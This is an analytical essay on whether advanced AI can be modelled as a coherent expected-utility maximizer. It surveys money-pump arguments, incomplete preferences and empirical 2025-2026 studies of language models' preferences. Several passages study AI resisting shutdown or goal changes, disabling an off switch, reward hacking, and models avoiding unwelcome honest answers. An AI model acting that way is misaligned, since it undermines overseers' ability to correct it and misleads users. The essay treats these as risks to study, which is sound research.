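In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument assumes that if we can't predict an agent's specific violations of coherence, we should reason about it as if it were coherent. He adds that no relevant case is known where this would fail, but that any such case would be a loophole. The purchasing agent whose rare lapses might wipe a company's records looks like such a case.

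The article describes another possible loophole, in which some violations may leave the AI no worse off. People could predict these violations, and the AI would have no reason to use even a little computing power to remove them. But such a violation can still make a large difference to what the AI does. Yudkowsky also makes an exception for systems that are powerful without being highly optimized, and advises developers not to rely on coherence alone to make their methods safe.

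### Preferences with gaps

Incomplete preferences are the most likely source of violations that lead to no loss. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) mentions Elliott Thornley's argument that no exploitation argument shows that an AI will have complete preferences. Thornley begins by arguing that the theorems people cite for the exploitation argument don't establish its conclusion. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losing money. Other theorems are about losses, but they either constrain only the agent's beliefs or assume complete preferences. The exploitation argument therefore has to depend on money-pump arguments, which require further premises about how the agent chooses.

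The agent from the earlier example has no preference between plan X, which takes 10 minutes, and plan Y, which takes an hour but is more accurate. If it has X and someone offers it Y, it may accept. If they then offer it a version of X that takes 11 minutes, it may accept again, because it has no preference between that and Y either. It would then have a plan that is simply worse than the one it started with.

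But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept. Thornley proposes a rule under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. It gave up the 10-minute X, so it refuses the 11-minute X and keeps Y. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it never preferred the 11-minute X to Y. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

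Gustafsson had already argued that a choice should depend only on the options that are still open. On this view the 10-minute X is a sunk cost and gives the agent no reason to refuse the slower one. He does allow the agent to be cautious, in the sense that it avoids any course that could turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. A cautious agent would decline to swap X for Y in the first place. But Gustafsson has a pump for cautious agents too. In terms of the two plans, the agent has the 10-minute X and knows it will get the following offers, which end as soon as it accepts one:

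1. Add one minute to X.
2. Add two minutes to X.
3. Swap X for Y.
4. Swap X for a version of Y that takes an extra minute.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps X as it is. At the fourth offer it might accept the slower Y, since it has no preference between that and X. Y is better than the slower Y, and X is not better than Y, so a cautious agent accepts Y at the third offer. At the second offer, it then has no preference between Y and a 12-minute X, so it might accept the 12-minute X. An 11-minute X is better than that, and Y is not better than an 11-minute X, so a cautious agent accepts the 11-minute X at the first offer, giving up a minute and getting nothing in return.

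An agent that follows Thornley's rule will not take the 12-minute X after turning down the 11-minute X, or the slower Y after turning down Y. It therefore ends up with either X or Y, and neither is worse than the 11-minute X. The dispute is over whether an agent may take account of options it no longer has. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent may not. Predictions about AI depend more on whether an AI could follow such a rule and whether it would lose by doing so. In these trades it would lose nothing, so pressure to avoid losses would not remove the rule.

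Some commenters replied to Thornley by appealing to the complete class theorem. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero. But the theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. It requires a single score for how well a policy does in each circumstance, and an agent that keeps speed and accuracy separate doesn't have one.

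One commenter used a money pump to argue for completeness. If the agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, and the agent won't object. But an agent with Thornley's rule will object as soon as a swap would leave it with something worse than it gave up. Another commenter made the negligibility claim that an agent with a gap in its preferences would differ only very slightly from an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but he doesn't try to settle the matter.

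### Would an AI bother to avoid exploitation?

Bales finds that the argument from exploitation fails more clearly for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This may be odd, but the agent avoids a risk each time it pays, so there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson also found only something close to a money pump for continuity. Bales suggests that one could keep the axiom just because it simplifies the model. Continuity would then be what Hindriks calls a tractability assumption, even if the other axioms rested on the argument from exploitation.

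Bales mainly disputes step 4. He accepts that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and that this will probably make the systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them immune. A money pump does no harm unless someone runs it or events happen to present the agent with the same choices. To run one deliberately, a trader has to know the AI's preferences and have the goods to trade. If the AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit.

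Coherent preferences also don't protect an AI against most of the ways people take advantage of each other, such as fraud, threats and better knowledge of the stock market. Developers might therefore do better to put their effort into teaching the AI about finance than into removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences. Removing those inconsistencies also takes computation.

An AI that helps to train its successor may have another reason to leave inconsistencies alone. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor would have to lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then give up resources to get A rather than C, even though the first AI considers A the worse outcome.

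Company boards show that an organization can do well despite circular preferences. Bales imagines a board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can be consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competition, yet many still decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles seldom do much harm or voting has other advantages.

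But a preference cycle that does the company little harm can still ruin a prediction of what its board will do. If the board votes on X against Y and then puts the winner against Z, it chooses Z. If it starts with Y against Z, it chooses X, and if it starts with Z against X, it chooses Y. A forecaster who assumed the board had one consistent ranking would miss that the order of the votes decides the outcome. Evidence that an agent's inconsistencies do it little harm therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can neglect them.

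Bales also mentions research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One possible explanation is that a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, so its preferences have more ways to conflict. He doesn't regard this or the example of the boards as decisive. He concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations that it often encounters and where exploitation is a real danger. He leaves open how close it will get.

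### Coherent about what?

So far we have taken it for granted that we can recognize a violation when we see one. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour whatever maximizes some utility function, if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action, and define

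*U(h, a) = 1* if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and *0* otherwise.

The agent gets the highest possible score at every step by doing whatever it does. This holds for a robot that only twitches and for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A. Shah therefore calls the requirement to look like an expected-utility maximizer "a vacuous constraint".

The same trick explains away a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, it got what it wanted each time. Katja Grace similarly argues that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped by the airline, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

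If we allow utility functions of this kind, everything counts as coherent and there are no lapses to neglect, but the model no longer predicts anything. To get predictions, we have to restrict what the utility function can depend on, for example to the traveller's final location and bank balance. The trip around the Bay Area violates coherence only under such a restriction, so we can't ask whether the violation is small until we have chosen one. A negligibility claim about coherence is therefore incomplete until its author has said what the agent is supposed to care about.

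Gustafsson's own restriction is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference. That may suit a theory of rationality, but for a forecast we need to know what the AI does care about, and we can't learn that from the axioms.

Lucius Bushnaq replies on the Effective Altruism Forum that expected utility theory does rule something out, though not sharply. The less coherent a system is, the longer the utility function needed to describe its behaviour. A function that rewards winning at chess is short and covers millions of games. The function for the twitching robot may have to list each twitch. This suggests a rough way to think about negligible lapses. If a short utility function and a few exceptions account for nearly everything an AI does, the model usefully summarises its behaviour, although the exceptions could still include the action we are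 worried about.

Grace (2021) objects in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while a forecaster wants to know what is likely. Coherence may not rule out any behaviour, but it can still make some behaviours more probable than others. She also argues that looking coherent from the outside isn't enough, and gives the example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars behave the same way, but only the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over.

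Her example is an AI assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to an upgrade with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for less than they could have had for $5. This sequence maximizes some utility function. But if the assistant is actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant, its makers and competition from less wasteful assistants could all push it towards consistency.

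Grace expects such changes to make an AI more goal-directed, by which she means that it consistently makes certain outcomes more likely. An agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it achieves less than one that settles on either. The changes are also more likely to produce a less conflicted version of the original agent than one that values an exact sequence of twitches. AI Impacts, Grace's organization, shared a copy of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Shah commented that he had meant something different from what she was answering. Grace says she agrees with him if he meant only that a coherent agent without goals is possible.

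Her argument about the direction of change is plausible, but it doesn't show that the lapses are small enough to neglect. Grace says we don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail Allais's test, though she notes that designers can sometimes do quickly what took evolution a very long time.

### Which predictions can do without the lapses?

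In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as a general standard for AI. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to fit all its preferences into one utility function, and that we can learn only a little from expected-utility analyses about how AI systems will behave. They would rather study the mechanisms inside such systems and the economic or evolutionary pressures on them. They also think developers could build AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but don't add up to a single utility function.

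Even so, the exploitation argument supports one negligibility claim fairly well. If a highly optimized AI values what it would lose to a simple money pump, often faces trades of this kind, and can correct the mistake with little effort, then its remaining violations of coherence are probably too small to let people make a steady profit from a pump worked out in advance. For the same reasons, it may be safe to assume that such an AI uses money or computing time fairly consistently in familiar situations. Experiments are needed to determine how far present language models meet even this standard.

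The exploitation argument gives much less support to the prediction that an AI will resist shutdown. Imagine an AI that writes reports. If two futures both end with its shutdown tonight, or both with its shutdown next week, it prefers the one with more finished reports. But it has no preference between any future that ends tonight and any that ends next week. Thornley has proposed designing AIs with gaps of roughly this kind. A modeller who assumes complete preferences has to treat the gap as indifference, so one extra report next week would make the modelled AI prefer the later shutdown. The modeller would then predict that the AI will give up something small to stay on, when in fact it has no preference that would lead it to do so. An AI following Thornley's rule would lose no money to a money pump, so the exploitation argument gives no reason to expect the gap to close.

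## What do tests of AI models' preferences show?

Whether an AI's inconsistencies are small enough to ignore is partly a question of fact. For language models, researchers can test this by asking a model to make thousands of choices and checking how well they fit together. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did this. Some found strong coherence and others found a lot of incoherence, mostly because they measured different things. A utility function that fits a model's choices in one test may not fit if someone changes the wording, the order of the options or the subject. It also may not predict what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences, and most predictions about dangerous AI depend on it doing so.

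### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so they used an algorithm to focus on pairs whose ranking was still unclear.

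They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve for outcome *x* has a mean *μₓ* and a standard deviation *σₓ*, which measures how widely the utilities spread around the mean. Each comparison works as though the language model drew one utility from each curve and chose the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

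*P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )*

where *Φ(z)* is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*.

Suppose a horse has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a kayak has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model should choose the horse with probability *Φ(1)*, or about 84%. If $10 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the kayak should also beat the $10 about 84% of the time, and the horse should beat it 99% of the time. A language model that made the first two choices at these rates but usually took the $10 over the horse would fit badly.

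Mazeika and colleagues checked the fitted utilities against answers they had held back, and the match improved as models became more capable. They also looked for preference cycles in sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles among the 20.7 million possible sets, but many of those would probably come from near-ties that the model would decide differently another time, so a trader couldn't reliably use them as a money pump.

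Ranking outcomes requires only completeness and transitivity. To test something closer to full expected utility theory, the researchers also asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The more capable a model was, the closer the utility of a gamble came to the average utility of its prizes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on a narrower subject, the choice between two investment portfolios. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of both portfolios, and the model had to reply with a single letter. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. For these, the researchers read the scores the model gave each letter just before answering, so they didn't have to repeat the question.

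All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts. When a model's first two choices implied a ranking of three portfolios, its third choice agreed with the ranking 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and between 96% and 100% of the time for the others. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the formula

*utility = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)*

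where a larger *β* means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model turned out to be risk averse, with *β* between about 0.003 and 0.011.

This range is wide enough to change decisions. For example, suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. Their utilities are 5 − 125*β* and 10 − 1,000*β*, so the safer portfolio is better if *β* is above about 0.0057. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, with a *β* of 0.0033, should therefore take the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, with a *β* of 0.0114, should take the safer one.

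Within a single test, a utility function describes the choices of many language models quite well. These models do not choose at random, and they do not often prefer a clearly worse investment.

### What forced choices and averages hide

If the agent that has no preference between a faster plan and a more accurate one must answer "A" or "B", its choice will look the same in the data as one based on a preference. If it always picked the faster plan out of habit, it would even seem to have a firm preference.

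Neither study measured completeness in the sense that matters for Thornley's argument about gaps in preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, and found that larger models more often gave the same answer across variations of a question. They acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't make preferences coherent. Buchanan and Foster measured only whether the model answered with one of the permitted letters. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.76 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other replies, so the score doesn't show whether it could rank the portfolios.

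When a model has no settled preference between two options, a single forced choice can't show whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. An experimenter could test this by slightly improving one option and checking whether the model then favours it, as it should if it was indifferent.

The order of the options also affects models' choices. In pairs where they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" appears to choose each outcome half the time, just as it would if it chose at random. They argue that favouring one letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they point out that the fitted utilities predict choices much better after the averaging.

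This improvement is some evidence that the averaged choices reflect an underlying ranking. It doesn't show that the models are indifferent in the remaining cases, since an agent with a gap in its preferences could behave the same way. Users also don't see these averages, because a person who asks an AI to choose between two suppliers usually asks once, with the suppliers in one order.

Buchanan and Foster measured how much the order matters in the seven open-weight models. They presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off between the two, and in 42% of pairs constructed to have equal utility for the model. So Mazeika and colleagues seem to be right that position matters most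 when a model has little reason to prefer either option. But 14% is still a large share of decisions for someone who uses the model to make ordinary trade-offs.

The measure of fit also misses some inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues scored their predictions only against the outcome an AI model chose more often. If the AI model chose the horse 60% of the time and the Thurstonian model predicted the horse, the prediction counted as correct despite the other 40% of answers. The fitted standard deviations can account for this variation, so the Thurstonian model can fit well even when an AI model often changes its answer between options with similar utilities.

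### The same preferences in other settings

If a model has one utility function, irrelevant changes to a question shouldn't alter that function. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for their preferences in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a correlation across hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects large differences, such as the one between an asteroid impact and a free kayak, so it can stay high even if many outcomes of similar value change order.

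The results of the portfolio experiment were more mixed. Under the main wording, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a *β* of 0.0091. When Buchanan and Foster gave it the same figures in a compact format, its *β* fell to 0.0002, so the fitted function would choose the safer of the two portfolios above under one wording and the riskier one under the other. Averaging the two values would describe a moderately cautious investor, which the model did not resemble under either wording. Gemma 4's *β* varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings. Asking models to explain their reasoning first also changed the estimates, making two of the four models tested less risk averse and two more so.

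Adding a bad option can also change a model's choices. If a third portfolio is worse than both of the originals, it shouldn't affect the odds of choosing one original over the other. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which concerns gambles rather than the set of available options. On a scale where 1 means the odds didn't change at all, the twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, for example from 30 to 1 down to 2 to 1. The model would still favour the same portfolio, but it would choose it 67% of the time instead of 97%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not.

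In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to one that hardly anybody notices. A model that prefers a moderate recession to some other misfortune should also prefer a mild recession to that misfortune. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. The researchers had each model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, and recorded how often it chose the step. They tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning mode on and off as two.

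Each configuration produced 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement. A curve passed if the model never chose a better step less often than a worse one. On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, and a version of GLM-4.5 not trained as an assistant did worst, at 10.1%. The models could tell which steps were better, since they picked the better one 97% of the time when comparing two steps directly. They became inconsistent when comparing each step with a fixed statement.

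The average pass rate overstates the lapses. A curve has six moves between steps, and one dip is enough to fail it. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of moves went the wrong way. The choices also had plenty of structure. Ajayi and colleagues used a step's position on its ladder and the identity of the fixed statement to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the step and one in which it didn't, their prediction gave the former a higher probability 92% of the time. With the steps shuffled, this fell to 66%.

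In another respect, the test is too lenient. A completely flat curve passes, for instance when the model prefers the fixed statement to every step on the ladder. That preference is reasonable but tells us little about coherence. The curves of Opus 4.6 were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them had a statistically detectable trend, so flatness may partly explain its lead over the other models. A curve that stays at 50% for several steps would also pass, although a gap in the model's preferences might produce such a curve.

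Mazeika and colleagues find cycles in less than 1% of cases and Ajayi and colleagues find failures in 40%, but both figures can be right. A dip in a curve need not produce a cycle. If a model chooses one step over the fixed statement 90% of the time and a better step only 80% of the time, the curve dips, which counts as a failure, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the statement. The studies also chose their outcomes differently. Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random from 500, and these will often be far apart in value, whereas Ajayi and colleagues used ladders whose neighbouring steps are close together by design. Models' rankings hold up well when the outcomes are far apart in value, but often fail when they are close.

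### From choices to behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences. A shopper may state in a survey that she would pay more for free-range eggs, then reveal a different preference by buying the cheap ones. The questions about kayaks and poverty elicit stated preferences, because the choices are hypothetical. The portfolio questions do too, because the models invest no money, although Buchanan and Foster call the answers revealed preferences.

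Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to make the choices count by requiring models to do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments:

- A model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and then did it.
- It chose which of two questions to answer. There were 200 questions, most of them from the website Quora, and each model faced 900 pairs.
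- It chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks compiled by OpenAI, and began the one it had chosen. There were 720 pairs. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, but the models didn't know this would happen.

The models had clear preferences. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, even when the amount of text was the same. They liked explaining concepts, disliked making ethical judgements, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The gap between a model's most and least favoured types of question typically corresponded to choosing the favoured type 97% of the time.

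These experiments show that coherent-looking preferences aren't confined to hypothetical questions. Doing a task is a real consequence of choosing it, but it isn't obvious that this matters to the model in the way that money matters to a shopper. We also can't tell from the experiments whether a model's stated preferences would have predicted its choices of task. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Yamin and others that compared stated and revealed preferences directly and found only moderate coherence.

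In one comparison, Mazeika and colleagues checked their fitted utilities against models' answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing from a long list, but predictions based on the utilities would still have been wrong in a large minority of cases. The comparison also covered only what the models said they would do, not what they did.

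Some of the utilities are disturbing, so it matters whether they affect behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked outright. If the preference affects only its answers to forced choices, it is much less dangerous.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes they apparently preferred. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, covering political policies and lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or by translating a passage from Chinese. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that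 the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each entry.

Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers found no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Offering a highly ranked outcome did no better than offering no outcome.

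The models could evidently do better, and the judges could recognize the improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction stressing how important it was to perform well, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. This answers the objection that the models were already trying as hard as they could and so had nothing extra to give for a better prize.

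The models did respond to the sponsor when it was going to fund something harmful. Their entries got worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than a weighing of outcomes. It is also possible that the models cared about the outcomes but didn't believe that a sponsor existed.

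Other behaviour may follow stated preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice on charitable donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate resembles answering a question about preferences much more than writing a better essay does.

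The seven models' choices were about as coherent as anyone has measured, yet the utilities still failed to predict how well the models did their work, so this is a different problem from inconsistency. A defender of the expected-utility model could say that the models were maximizing something else, such as following instructions. That may well be true, but then the utility function from the forced choices doesn't govern their work, and its good fit is no evidence that any utility function does.

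### How large are the lapses?

The studies measured several kinds of lapse, and each matters for some predictions and not for others.

| Lapse | Measured size | Negligible for predicting | Not negligible for predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a portfolio that is worse on both counts | None in 1,260 pairs (Buchanan and Foster) | Routine choices between a good and a bad investment | Whether a rare lapse will ever cause a disaster |
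| Preference cycles among varied outcomes | Under 1% of sets of three in the largest models (Mazeika and colleagues) | Which of two very different outcomes a model will say it prefers | Whether a trader who searches long enough can find a cycle |
| Choosing by position | 14% of trade-offs, 42% of near-ties (Buchanan and Foster) | A model's average choice over both orders | What a seller gains by controlling the order |
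| Choosing an outcome less often after it improves | At least one move in 15, on average (Ajayi and colleagues) | The general direction of a model's preferences | Choices between options of similar value |

Even a model that never lapsed in 1,260 pairs could have a true lapse rate as high as 0.3%. An agent with that rate would have about a 95% chance of lapsing at least once in 1,000 choices. The purchasing agent that could wipe a company's records had to lapse no more than about once in 100,000 trades. An experimenter would need roughly 300,000 trials without a lapse to establish a rate that low, in conditions like those the agent will face.

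Predictions about future AI also depend on whether lapses become rarer as models improve, and the results conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that lapses do become rarer. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding the models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60, and a correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with every model included, because they still count cycles caused by position bias as cycles. Mazeika and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they treat the same bias as a way of expressing indifference.

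Ajayi and colleagues found no clear trend. GPT-5.4 mini passed more of the ladder tests than the full-sized GPT-5.4, and the small Llama 3.1 did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, including the smallest from 25% to 58%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

The portfolio results suggest that different kinds of lapse may change in different ways as models get larger. Buchanan and Foster tested two sizes of both Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. In each family the larger model's rankings were more transitive, but adding a bad third option changed its odds more. This may be partly because the larger models had stronger preferences, which left more room for the odds to change. Two families are too few to settle this, but more capable models probably produce fewer outright cycles. The evidence that they become less sensitive to wording,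 order and menus is weak.

Mazeika and colleagues report the result most relevant to the prediction that an AI will resist changes to its goals. They described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed, and found that more capable models tended to rank the larger reversals lower. They point out that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Inferring resistance from a ranking requires assuming that the model acts to bring about what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested a modest version of that assumption with essays and translations, and it failed.

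The prediction that an AI will give something up to avoid shutdown depends on whether it has a preference between futures of different lengths or a gap in its preferences there. None of these experiments was designed to distinguish a gap from indifference, so their results don't yet establish whether such a gap is negligible.

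## Can the limits on an AI's optimization be neglected?

The expected-utility model also assumes unbounded optimization, which no real machine achieves in every situation. A modeller who knows this but still uses the model is usually making the negligibility assumption that the AI comes close enough to the best action for the modeller's purpose.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Before judging this claim we need to know what it is about, because people who call an AI an unbounded optimizer may mean any of these:

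- Unlimited computation. The agent can work out the consequences of every action at no cost.
- Always taking the best option. The agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility, however it finds it.
- Never having enough. The agent's utility keeps rising with the amount of something, such as money or paperclips.

The expected-utility formula only requires the agent to take the best option. A noughts-and-crosses program can do that on the cheapest computer, with no goal beyond winning the game. A compulsive gambler seldom makes the best bet, even though no amount of money is ever enough for them.

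A maximizer with a limited goal won't necessarily stop, though. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure that it has 100. Counting them again, or making a spare, would raise its expected utility slightly. If the agent loses nothing it cares about by doing this, it will keep going, and it may look insatiable. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, could stop at 99.9%.

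Few predictions about real AI systems require unlimited computation, although some mathematical models, such as the idealized agent AIXI, assume it. Predicting that an AI will resist a change to its goals requires assuming only that it can compare a few plans and notice a large difference between them. Predicting that a content recommender will find the most harmful way to hold people's attention requires assuming that it gets close to the best of an enormous number of options. Predicting that an AI will acquire resources forever requires assuming either that it never has enough or that it maximizes so strictly that it keeps using resources for tiny gains in certainty.

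### How close is close enough?

The case for neglecting the limits is that an advanced AI may outmatch people as thoroughly as a strong chess program outmatches a beginner. If an AI is that much better than people at everything relevant, its remaining mistakes won't help anyone who is trying to stop it.

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. It would be unwise to base a prediction on the assumption that they plan badly. But skill at tasks doesn't show that a system is maximizing one objective. It may be following instructions, or using methods it learned in training, with no goal that extends beyond the task. A system could also be far better than people and still not be close to the best possible, since people may be far from it themselves.

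A simple model shows when a shortfall matters. Suppose an agent doesn't always take the best option but chooses option *i*, with utility *uᵢ*, with probability

*P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)*

where *exp(x)* is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over all the options. If *β* is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it takes the best option more and more reliably.

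With two options worth 1.0 and 0.9, and *β* = 10, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. It picks the better option more often when the difference is larger. In the earlier example of an AI whose designers want to change its goals, blocking the change was worth 90 and submitting was worth 20. On a scale from 0 to 1 these become 0.9 and 0.2, and an agent with *β* = 10 blocks the change 99.9% of the time, so we can treat it as a maximizer for that prediction.

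If the same agent has one option worth 1.0 and 1,000 options worth 0.9, it picks the best option only 0.3% of the time. Each inferior option is less likely to be chosen than the best one, but together they are far more likely. With *β* = 100, the agent picks the best option 96% of the time. If there are *n* inferior options and each is worse by *d*, the agent picks the best one more than half the time only if *β* is greater than *ln(n)/d*. For a difference of 0.1, that threshold is about 69 with 1,000 inferior options and about 138 with a million. Since *β* only has to double for this thousandfold increase, a steadily improving AI might keep up with a growing number of options. But if the differences in value shrink by a factor of ten, *β* has to grow by a factor of ten.

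Even with 1,001 options, whether the limit is negligible depends on the question. An agent with *β* = 10 gets an average utility of 0.90, against 1.0 for a maximizer, and the difference is negligible for a rough estimate of how well the agent will do. But if the single best option is to disable the off switch, a maximizer will certainly choose it, while this agent has a 0.3% chance of doing so. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance that the agent disables the switch at least once rises to about 93%, so the limit protects us only for a while. And if the best option is harmless and the 1,000 options with slightly lower utility are dangerous, the limited agent is much more dangerous than the maximizer.

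### When the objective is slightly wrong

Limits on optimization matter most when an AI pursues a flawed measure of what people want. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

For example, suppose a developer generates many candidate programs and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score equals the quality, except that one candidate in 10,000 exploits a bug in the scoring and scores 10 despite having a quality of 0. The best-scoring of 10 candidates has an average quality of about 1.5. With 1,000 candidates, the average rises to about 2.9, because usually none of them exploits the bug. But 100,000 candidates will almost certainly include one that does, and the winner will then have a quality of 0. As the number of candidates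 grows, the winning score keeps rising, but the winner's average quality rises at first and then falls to almost 0.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once. One remedy they study is to choose among the candidates with the *exp(βu)* rule, using the score as *u*, so that no single inflated score determines the outcome.

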